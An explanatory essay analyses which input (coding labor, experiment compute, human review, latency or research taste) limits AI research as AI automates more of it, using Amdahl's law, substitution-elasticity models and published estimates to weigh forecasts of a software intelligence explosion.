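# How the main bottleneck in AI research shifts as AI takes over more of the work

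## The steps of AI research and what it means for one of them to set the pace

Companies improve their large AI models in two ways. They train new models with more computing power ("compute"), and they improve the software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods that turn a given amount of compute into a capable model. The software improves through research, and AI systems now do a growing share of that research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

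But writing code is only part of AI research. Someone still has to choose what to try, chips have to run the test, and usually a person has to decide whether to believe the result. When AI speeds up one part of research, the parts it hasn't sped up start to set the pace, and forecasts of how fast AI will improve depend heavily on which parts those are.

### One research cycle

Suppose a researcher at such a company suspects that a small change to a model's architecture would let it learn the same things with less compute. She first has to decide whether to test the idea ahead of dozens of others. Someone then codes the change, prepares a training dataset, writes a script to launch the run and fixes whatever breaks. The experiment waits until chips are available, then runs for hours or days. If the new model scores better, she tries to work out whether the cause was her idea or a bug. Then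 she decides whether to drop the idea, alter it or try it on a larger model.

Many such cycles go on at once. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion to the AI 2027 scenario, describes a typical month at an AI company. Most of the company's compute goes into one big training run, and teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with tiny warm-up runs in between to catch bugs. Ideas that work at one scale move to a larger one, and the best go into the big run. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiment.

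For *Automation of AI R&D*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their working days and asked which tasks AI would take over. Their answers are more than two years old, but they match the steps of AI research well.

| Step | Main inputs | How Owen's interviewees rated it for automation |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an idea | Judgment | Hard for overall research direction, unclear for detailed plans |
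| Write and debug the code | Coding labor | Easier, though unclear for performance engineering |
| Run the experiment | Experiment compute, clock time | Easier for monitoring runs, unclear for organizing large ones |
| Check and interpret the result | Human attention, judgment | Hard |
| Decide what to do next | Judgment | Unclear |

The interviewees also noted that high-level planning takes relatively little of a researcher's time but matters a great deal to whether a project succeeds. The hours spent on each step are therefore a poor guide to which step matters most.

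Running an experiment uses both compute and clock time. Experiment compute is the computing power a company uses to test ideas, rather than to do the final training run or serve customers. A company with twice as much experiment compute can run twice as many experiments at once, but a run that takes four days may still take four days. The wait from launch to result is called experiment latency. Attention and judgment also differ. Attention is the hours spent reading code and results, and a company can get more of it by hiring. Judgment is the quality of the decisions. Researchers call it research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right lessons from them.

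People disagree about how much taste the cycle needs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that the field mostly advances without brilliant ideas. In *Automating AI Research*, he describes a loop in which people take a system that works, scale up some part of it, see what breaks, fix it and scale up again. If he is right, most of the judgment in the table is fairly ordinary, and a shortage of original ideas would slow research less than people tend to expect.

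### Finding the binding constraint

An input is the binding constraint when more of it would raise output and more of the others would do little. It can be identified by asking which input would raise output most if it were doubled while the others stayed fixed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give an example that works almost like this test. Suppose a company's most valuable team, which normally gets perhaps 20% of the research compute, gets all of it. They guess that the team would go only about 1.5 times faster with five times the compute, because the chips would sit idle or do something unimportant while people wrote the next experiment. If AI wrote the code almost instantly, the team's bottleneck would move from coding labor to compute. The next experiment could start soon after the last one ended, and five times the compute would give close to five times the speed.

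They also collected informal polls that asked researchers a version of the question directly. In one, the median answers from six AI safety researchers were that ten times as much compute would make them 1.18 times as fast, and that a tenth as much would slow them to 0.6 times their current speed. Compute was not the main bottleneck for these six. But safety work tends to need less compute than work on the largest models, and Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a tenth as much compute would slow researchers at the leading companies to 0.4 times their current speed. So the answer can differ between teams, even within one company. It also holds only at the time of the test, since doubling one input may make another the main bottleneck.

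Sometimes the test gives nearly the same result for two inputs. Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, and without researchers there would be no experiments worth running. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a 2026 Redwood Research post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gives a rule of thumb for weighing the two. On his central guess, doubling the speed of everyone's work while holding compute fixed makes software research go about 1.46 times as fast, and doubling experiment compute alone makes it go about 1.37 times as fast, so both inputs limit the pace, labor slightly more. But Greenblatt also finds it somewhat plausible that the weights are as lopsided as 70 to 30, in either direction. Labor would clearly be the scarcer input at one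 end of that range and compute at the other, so a company could be quite unsure which to buy more of.

### Three measures of speed

Claims about how much AI speeds up research often slide between three quantities.

Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers complete coding work with AI than without it. AI R&D uplift is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it (AI 2027 calls this the "AI R&D progress multiplier"). The overall pace of AI progress is how fast models become more capable from all causes, including growth in training compute.

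A calculation by Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, shows how far apart these can be. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI coding tools. If we treat that as a coding uplift of 8, and assume as Kwa did that coding took about half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI didn't help with the other half, a researcher gets about 2.8 times as much done. Researchers still have to share a fixed stock of chips, so Kwa applied the weights from Redwood Research and arrived at an AI R&D uplift of about 1.77.

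Accounting for training compute lowers the estimate again. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better software and one-third to bigger training runs, and AI coders don't make training runs bigger. If two-thirds of progress goes 1.77 times as fast and the rest continues at its old speed, overall progress is about 1.5 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland attributed about half of progress to training compute, which makes the overall figure about 1.4. An eightfold gain in coding is therefore consistent with an overall gain of only 40 or 50%.

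Every step in this estimate is uncertain, and the eightfold figure may be the most uncertain. Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by a factor near the middle of that range, real output rose about 4.4 times. If AI also helps less with the code that matters most, Kwa's estimate of the speedup for all of a researcher's work drops from 2.8 to around 2. However, Kwa assumed that AI gave no help with work other than coding, and a speedup of 1.3 times there would raise the original 2.8 to 3.2.

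Surveys are also confusing because "uplift" can refer to different comparisons. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as without any AI. Greenblatt doubted that AI was worth as much to Anthropic as having everyone do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking, and guessed that the figure on that definition was nearer 1.55. An engineer may be right that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, but many of those tasks were only worth doing because AI made them quick.

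One can also work backwards from the overall pace of progress to estimate how much researchers must have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main public evidence on the overall pace at a leading company. METR had unusual access, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. They estimated that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated that if AI caused this acceleration, software would have to be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and researchers would need a speedup of very roughly 4 to 9 times. Cotra then raised the guess for researchers to about 10 times, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes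 faster.

A company can move faster because it bought more chips, not only because it uses AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli puts the share below half, arguing that a company with faster researchers has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that this compute accounts for part of the acceleration.

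### Two milestones and a proposed order

Coding labor is the first constraint that AI is relaxing. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, uses two milestones to mark how far automation has gone. One is the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Under the more exact definition in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the company could remove every human coder and work as fast as it would with only human coders and no AI, while spending at most 5% of its compute on the coding AI. Claude's 80% share of Anthropic's merged code does not show whether Anthropic has reached this milestone, because the people who direct and review that code might still be worth more than the AI.

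A Superhuman AI Researcher can do the whole job of the best human AI researchers, so the company no longer needs them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues describe it as the point at which the company would rather rely solely on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The more exact definition requires the AI to be an Automated Coder already and to have research taste that matches that of a staff whose members are all as good as the company's top researcher. Between the two milestones, code is no longer scarce, but human judgment still is. This period may be short. In November 2026 they forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

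The bottleneck that follows coding labor is less clear. A commonly proposed order starts with experiment compute, because once code is easy to produce, researchers have more experiments ready than chips to run them on. Human review comes next, as AI produces more code and results than people can check. Experiment latency is third, because some experiments must wait for the results of others, and adding chips or reviewers doesn't remove that wait. The last bottleneck is either good ideas or ground truth, meaning a reliable way to tell whether research is right or valuable.

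This order is a hypothesis, and published accounts from companies and forecasters already differ from it in places. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that human code review had become a bottleneck there, and expected that choosing experiments would matter more as Claude learned to run them. In its account, compute is the last bottleneck and sets the pace more or less alone once AI can build its own successors. The AI Futures Project assumed in its model that experiment compute will be the bottleneck, and one of its forecasters wrote that limits on serial speed, which would include latency, needed more thought.

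Several observations could count against the proposed order. Chips might stand idle while finished work waits for a reviewer, which would put review before compute in the order. Compute and review might also become limiting together, so that doubling either one alone helps about equally and neither comes first. Or a team that trains large models and a team that writes tools for them might hit different limits in the same month, so the company as a whole would have no single order.

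## How easing one constraint makes another bind

Whether experiment compute becomes the next bottleneck after coding depends on how one constraint gives way to another, which simple arithmetic largely explains. Suppose, for illustration, that a research cycle takes 100 hours, with 50 for coding, 25 for running experiments, 15 for review and 10 for choosing the next step.

### Amdahl's law

If AI makes coding 100 times faster, the 50 hours of coding in a 100-hour cycle shrink to half an hour. Everything else still takes 50 hours, so the cycle takes 50.5 hours and goes 1.98 times as fast. Making coding instant would raise the speedup only to 2. Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in coding speed, which gives a speedup of 1.82.

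This is Amdahl's law, which takes its name from Gene Amdahl, a computer architect who made the argument in 1967 about computers that split their work among many processors. Suppose a fraction f of the original time goes to a step that becomes s times faster, and nothing else changes. Then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

and however large s becomes, the speedup can't pass 1/(1 − f).

Once AI speeds up the coding, the other steps matter more. Experiments take as long as before, but they now fill about half of the cycle instead of a quarter. Halving the time they take saves 12.5 hours in either cycle, but it makes the original cycle 1.14 times as fast and the new one 1.33 times as fast.

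Anthropic used Amdahl's law to explain its code review bottleneck. It had the same problem outside engineering, where employees with highly capable models came up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue.

There is more disagreement about how far Amdahl's law limits AI progress as a whole. AI 2027 forecasts that AI R&D uplift will eventually reach about 2,000, but *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post responding to it, doubts that such numbers are possible. In a hypothetical case, AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives little help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research as a whole can go at most 100 times faster.

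A commenter pointed out that the later AI 2027 milestones rule this case out, because a Superhuman AI Researcher has to match the best people at whatever would otherwise hold the work up. If it is only as good as a person at the last ten activities but does them 30 times faster, the limit on the overall speedup rises from 100 to 3,000. The post's writer accepted that the objection had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. They still disagreed about how long it would take to reach full automation, and about compute, which faster AI workers don't supply by themselves. So Amdahl's law is little help in predicting the pace after full automation, but it still applies as long as people do some of the steps.

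The law also makes assumptions that fit AI research only roughly. It assumes a fixed split between the part of the work that speeds up and the part that doesn't, as *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026), a paper on computer architecture, notes. It also assumes that the amount of work stays the same. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the formula to teams of AI agents, contrasts this assumption with Gustafson's law, the observation that people can use extra capacity to take on more work in the same time. An engineer with a coding agent may well start five projects instead of finishing one early.

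Amdahl's law also accounts for time spent but not for what each cycle achieves. The AI 2027 forecasters argued that an AI much better than people at choosing experiments could more than double the pace of progress, even if each experiment took as long to set up as before. The critical post allowed for some of this but objected that AI research has many more parts than choosing and setting up experiments, and that skill at choosing them will probably arrive late.

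Finally, the formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, applies the same arithmetic to chip design and explains why real projects depart from it. Engineers can check one part of a design while AI generates another, which shortens the project even if the total work stays the same. But faster generation may save no time if finished designs are already waiting for a reviewer.

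### Projects that share people and chips

An AI company runs many research cycles at once, so the number of experiments each input can support per month is a more useful measure than the hours one cycle takes. If every experiment needs some of each input, the input that can support the fewest experiments limits how many the company can complete.

Suppose coding labor can support 100 experiments a month at first, and this number doubles every 5 months as AI improves. Compute can support 150 a month at first and doubles every 10 months. Reviewers can check a fixed number of experiments each month, 300 in one case and 200 in another.

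| Month | Coding labor supports | Compute supports | Output if reviewers can check 300 | Output if reviewers can check 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 150 | 100 (labor binds) | 100 (labor binds) |
| 3 | 152 | 185 | 152 (labor binds) | 152 (labor binds) |
| 6 | 230 | 227 | 227 (compute binds) | 200 (review binds) |
| 9 | 348 | 280 | 280 (compute binds) | 200 (review binds) |
| 12 | 528 | 345 | 300 (review binds) | 200 (review binds) |

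With 300 reviews a month, labor is the bottleneck until month 5.85, when labor and compute can each support 225 experiments. Compute is then the bottleneck until month 10, when it can support 300 experiments and review becomes the bottleneck. This order of labor, compute, then review is the one commonly proposed.

If reviewers can handle 200 experiments a month, labor reaches that limit in month 5, when there is still enough compute for 212. Review is the bottleneck from then on. Changing this one starting value means that compute never becomes the bottleneck. By month 12 the company has chips for 345 experiments a month but finishes 200, so about 40% of the chips are idle.

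The order of bottlenecks changes at a capacity of 225 reviews a month, where the labor and compute limits are equal. A company that can check 220 skips the compute bottleneck, while one that can check 230 hits it for only about ten days. Predicting the order for a company this close to the threshold requires knowing its review capacity to within a few percent, and review capacity is hard to define that precisely.

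The example also shows that easing a binding constraint may raise output only a little before another one binds. In month 8, compute limits the company to 261 experiments, while reviewers can handle 300. Doubling the chips would raise output by only 15%, because the company would then hit the reviewers' limit.

Under Wang's condition for shared reviewers and tools, filtering candidates before review can also ease the constraint without hiring. The load on reviewers is the number of candidates that arrive each month, times the share sent to review, times the hours each review takes, divided by the reviewer hours available. If the load is above 1, the backlog keeps growing, and waits become long even before it reaches 1. If a review takes 2 hours and the reviewers have 600 hours a month, they can review 300 results. In month 12 the chips could deliver 345, a load of 1.15. If a cheap automatic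 check discards the least promising quarter, the load falls to about 0.86. Wang cautions that such filters should decide which candidates get resource-intensive review first and should not quietly replace a required final check.

### When one input can partly replace another

The rule that the scarcest input sets output is too strict. Researchers who are short of chips can think harder about which experiments to run, or test ideas on smaller models. Researchers with plenty of chips can try things they haven't thought through. Economists often describe this partial replacement with the constant-elasticity formula:

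R = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here R is the pace of research, L is labor (people and AI together) and K is experiment compute, all measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. α is the weight on labor, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches 0, the formula approaches the scarcest-input rule. When σ is above 1, labor can make up for any shortage of compute.

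When σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, adding labor can speed up research only to a ceiling. Because ρ is negative, the term L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows, leaving only the compute term. If α is 0.5 and compute stays at 1, the pace approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). For σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and research can go at most twice as fast. For σ = 0.9, ρ is −1/9 and the ceiling is 2⁹, or 512 times the original pace. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling.

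| σ | Pace with 10 times the labor | Pace with 100 times the labor | Pace with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.41 | 3.72 | 5.04 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | No ceiling |

The figures for σ = 0.5 match Amdahl's law exactly, including the 1.98 from the 100-hour cycle. At σ = 1 the formula becomes R = L^α K^(1−α), and doubling compute multiplies output by 1.41 however much labor there is. No input ever fully binds. Redwood Research's rule of thumb for weighing labor against compute has this form. The choice of σ makes little difference for small speedups, but over a large increase in labor, a compute bottleneck would not show up under this rule even if one existed.

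It is hard to tell from past data which row of the table is right. If a company doubles its labor and keeps its compute fixed, the formula gives a speedup of 1.33 for σ = 0.5, 1.40 for σ = 0.9 and 1.41 for σ = 1. The last two are almost impossible to tell apart, yet only σ = 0.9 implies a ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, raises a similar problem with economists' estimates. These often come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, but forecasters apply them to increases of a thousandfold or more. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of the formula to data from four AI companies and got opposite answers about whether labor can replace compute.

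Kwa also applied the formula to another pair of inputs, coding and the rest of a researcher's job. If the two had to go together in fixed proportions, and coding took half of the time, then even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because researchers would spend all of their time on the rest of the job, do twice as much of it, and need twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code, so fixed proportions don't fit, at least if the extra code is real output.

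Kwa also considered a σ of 0.3 between coding and other work. At that value, AI would have to make coding about 114 times faster for researchers to produce eight times the code, and they would spend only 3.5% of their time coding. Kwa found that implausible and concluded that σ was at least 0.5. This assumes researchers divide their time sensibly. If they write extra code because it has become fun, the true σ could be lower.

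*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the formula describes how inputs combine in a single period, while better algorithms also make the same chips and AI workers more productive in the next one. A ceiling of 2 on this month's pace therefore doesn't determine how fast research will go next year. The formula can show which input limits output at a given time, but a forecast also needs a model of how the inputs grow.

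### Jones's model of research tasks

All of these examples treat labor as a single quantity, but AI takes over research task by task. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones models this with a team that divides a fixed budget between people and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. He argues that predicting AI's effect on a research field requires estimating the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In his model, the parameter θ represents the strength of the bottlenecks, as ρ does in the formula above.

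With θ = −1, the pace of research is the harmonic average of output on all the tasks, so the lowest outputs affect it most. In a 2026 talk, *AI in Research & Development*, Jones gave the example of a team whose productivity is 1 at half of its tasks and infinite at the other half. Its overall productivity, the harmonic average, is only 2.

Jones then calculates how much faster research could go under different kinds of AI progress. In most of his examples, he assumes that θ is −1 and that a third of the budget goes to machines. Where the share of tasks done by machines matters, he also assumes that it starts at half.

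| What changes | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do | 2.25 |
| The same, but only for the half of machine tasks that AI performs | 1.44 |
| Machines take over every human task, with no gain in productivity | 2.25 |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

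The first figure is higher than Amdahl's law would suggest. If a third of the work becomes instant, the speedup should be 1.5. But Jones's team can also move the third of its budget that it no longer needs to the remaining tasks, which then get 1.5 times as much money. Multiplying the two gives 2.25. So a company that quickly moves people and money to its new bottleneck can get well past the limit from Amdahl's law, though the remaining tasks still limit its speedup.

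The table also shows that how many tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does any one of them. Jones finds that for a tenfold speedup, machines have to take over at least roughly half of the tasks that people now do, and with only half they would need to be almost infinitely productive. With 60% of the tasks, they would need to become about 100 times as productive as now, and with 80%, about ten times. This suggests that for AI companies, further gains in coding will soon be worth less than modest help with review or with choosing experiments.

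Jones takes the share of tasks left to people as given. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lets that share shrink as AI improves, so each gain in capability also eases the human bottleneck. The ceiling on research therefore rises too, and how much it matters depends on whether it rises faster than research approaches it.

As evidence of how strong bottlenecks are in practice, Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which found a negative θ in every field and a value of about −1 in the median field. He adds that statistical software does in a minute what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. The θ estimates came from differences in who was on a team, not differences in machines, so they are only weak evidence about how AI workers and chips combine.

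Jones expects the amount AI speeds up research to differ by field. Very capable AI could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking, but it may help only modestly in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work. AI research involves both thinking and experiments, and people who disagree about the compute bottleneck mostly disagree about how much the need for experiments limits progress.

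### What fixes the order

Three things decide which constraint comes next, and each can change the order by itself.

**Starting capacities** matter because some inputs have slack and others don't. In the case with 200 reviews a month, compute never binds. If the company starts with enough compute for 120 experiments instead of 150, compute binds from about month 2.6 and review from month 7.4, which restores the proposed order. A capacity that has had slack for years can also start to bind suddenly. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a lack of inputs has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of using many inputs at once. If AI makes research inputs grow extremely fast, that difficulty may matter much more.

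**Growth rates** determine which capacity falls behind. If compute again starts at 150 and review at 200, but compute doubles every 20 months instead of every 10, compute binds from month 3.9 and review takes over in month 8.3. Companies choose some of these rates. They can buy more chips when compute is short, and hire people or build AI reviewers when review is short. If a company keeps spending on whatever is scarcest, its constraints will tend to bind at about the same time, and an outsider may see no clear order.

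The more easily labor and compute substitute for each other, the less sharply the bottleneck shifts between them. Suppose labor has grown tenfold while compute has stayed fixed. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, doubling labor raises output by 5% and doubling compute raises it by 83%, so compute clearly binds. If σ is 0.9, the gains are 34% and 47%. Compute is still slightly scarcer, but a company could reasonably spend its next dollar on either.

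Substitutability may also increase over time. Forethought notes that estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, possibly because firms need time to reorganize around whatever has become plentiful. A company might therefore hit a hard compute limit in the first months after a jump in AI labor and find ways around much of it later, for instance by learning to get the same information from smaller experiments.

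## Experiment compute

AI can write the code for a thousand experiments almost as easily as for ten, but every experiment still needs chips. If a useful experiment takes 1% as much compute as a company's main training run, then 100 experiments take as much compute as the main run, and 1,000 take as much as ten. If the company can't spare that much compute, faster coding only increases the number of experiments waiting to run.

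Experiments already use most of the research compute at some companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments, meaning any training that didn't directly shape a released model, and only 10% on final training runs. Experiments were also the main cost of a four-day research campaign that AI agents ran in *Athanor* (2026). Renting GPUs for the experiments accounted for 91% of the roughly $11,800 bill and running the agents for 9%, so free AI labor would have saved little.

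Testing ideas on small models takes less compute, but the results can mislead. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. One of them said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for the smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2. A team that tested the method only on small models might therefore have dropped it.

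According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found efficiency gains of about 1.5 times a year in small training runs and 2.5 times a year in the largest ones.

They also use two simple formulas to show why this matters. Let A be the quality of algorithms and T the compute in a training run. If capability equals A × T, better algorithms help without limit. If it equals min(A, T) × T, they help only until A reaches T, and a company with fixed compute can't get past T². Real progress probably lies between the two. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their companies kept building larger runs. If compute stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that make better use of smaller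 runs.

### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labor and compute replace each other by looking at what AI companies bought. If a company wants a given amount of research for the least money, it will use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The strength of that response gives the elasticity of substitution:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/p)

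Here K is research compute, H is headcount, w is the average wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. The data are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This version gives a σ of 2.58, so labor and compute are strong substitutes, and adding many AI researchers could keep speeding up research even if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

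As training runs grow, the experiments needed to improve them may have to grow too, so Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ were 0, extra labor would achieve nothing without more experiments.

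An example with made-up numbers shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and a company ends up with 100 times as much research compute per employee. Use rose by the square of the price change, so σ is 2. Now suppose the largest training runs also grew 1,000-fold. An experiment at a fixed fraction of that size now costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and the company can run only a tenth as many per employee. The price rose 100-fold and use fell 10-fold, so σ is 0.5.

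Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards (16 observations) | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 (23 observations) | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only (11 observations) | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
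| Local wages as an instrument, to reduce bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the 0.89 estimate is below 1, the threshold under which research speed has a ceiling. With equal weights on labor and compute, it would limit research to roughly 300 times the current pace. The margin of error includes 1, so the estimate doesn't establish that there is a ceiling.

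The data are weak in other ways too. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and sites such as Glassdoor. Most importantly, Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in the same year that implies experiments used about nine times as much compute as final training runs, though the definitions may differ. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the estimate of σ wouldn't change, but it could if the true ratio shifted over the decade.

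The fixed ratio most undermines the estimate near 0, because it means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data. The regression can therefore only pick up changes in headcount, and the result shows little more than that headcounts barely responded to relative prices for a given amount of training compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

Both of them co-wrote a paper with Cunningham and others, which calls the findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies randomly assign labor and compute to teams or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

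### The case that compute binds late

The disagreement matters most for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps speeding up through better software alone. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is below 1, such an explosion requires ideas to become so much easier to find over time that human researchers could set one off without AI. They consider this fairly implausible.

In a Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson says there is a good chance compute won't slow an intelligence explosion until its late stages. He starts from an estimate of 0.7 for σ in US manufacturing. The same value in AI research would cap the speed of AI software progress at about six times today's, but he gives several reasons to think AI research has a higher σ.

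He argues that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The supply of experiments therefore grows along with that of AI researchers, even if the company buys no chips. But better algorithms also make the next frontier model more capable for the same compute. If experiments have to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest run, the company can run no more of them than before. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about efficiency gains.

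Davidson replies that the last ten years contradict this. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, but weaker evidence about the future, because AI companies hired many more researchers over the same period and some of the measured improvement came from algorithms that only help in larger runs. With fixed compute, progress would have to come from more AI labor, without more researchers or larger runs.

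Davidson also thinks that economists' estimates miss the value of better workers, because they measure the effect of adding workers to a factory, while AI researchers will also become smarter and faster. He cites a survey in which the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its top employee. However, an interviewee in Forethought's study argued that skill at choosing experiments has an upper limit, because results are noisy and past experiments are only a limited guide to what to try next.

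Economists' estimates imply that unlimited superintelligent labor would speed up AI software progress by between 2 and 100 times. Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 times implausible and doubts any below 30, because superintelligent researchers could do so much to improve every part of the process. He is judging a situation nobody has seen, and he accepts that a skeptic could simply believe in a low ceiling.

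He also argues that AI can improve in many ways, and only one of them has to avoid the compute bottleneck. Researchers could, for instance, extrapolate from small experiments or build better software around existing models. But the cheap improvements may run out. METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that each 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

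Finally, the higher long-run estimates of σ suggest that companies need time to reorganize around plentiful labor. Davidson expects fast AI researchers to do this in only days or weeks, but they would have to test any new way of doing research, and those tests would compete for the same chips.

He concludes that σ is probably between about 0.83 and 1, and that within this range compute makes little difference until AI labor has grown enormously. This seems to understate the importance of compute somewhat. With equal weights and a thousandfold increase in labor, research goes 32 times as fast if σ is 1 but only about 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83. He gives a 10–40% chance of a large explosion, in which effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

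Compute could also prevent an explosion without imposing a ceiling. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) define the returns to research effort (r) as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. An explosion requires r to stay above 1, and their central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. But those figures assume that all of the research input grows as AI improves. If compute accounts for two-thirds of the input, as they estimate from AI companies' spending, and only labor grows, r falls to a third of its estimated value. All the estimates are then below 1 even with σ equal to 1, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up.

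### The slow corporations argument

A thought experiment about three companies provides a different argument for Davidson's side. All three have the same total compute over the period they work, but very different amounts of labor.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, like a leading AI company that hired quickly | Among the world's 100 best |
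| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research, and it gets 50 years to work because its AIs think 50 times as fast as people. SlowCorp would probably get much less done than NormalCorp, perhaps only what NormalCorp does in a tenth of its time or less. If so, the argument is that losing this much labor slows research at least tenfold, so gaining a similar amount should speed it up by a similar factor. The proposed best guess is that AutomatedCorp would work at about 20 times the normal pace.

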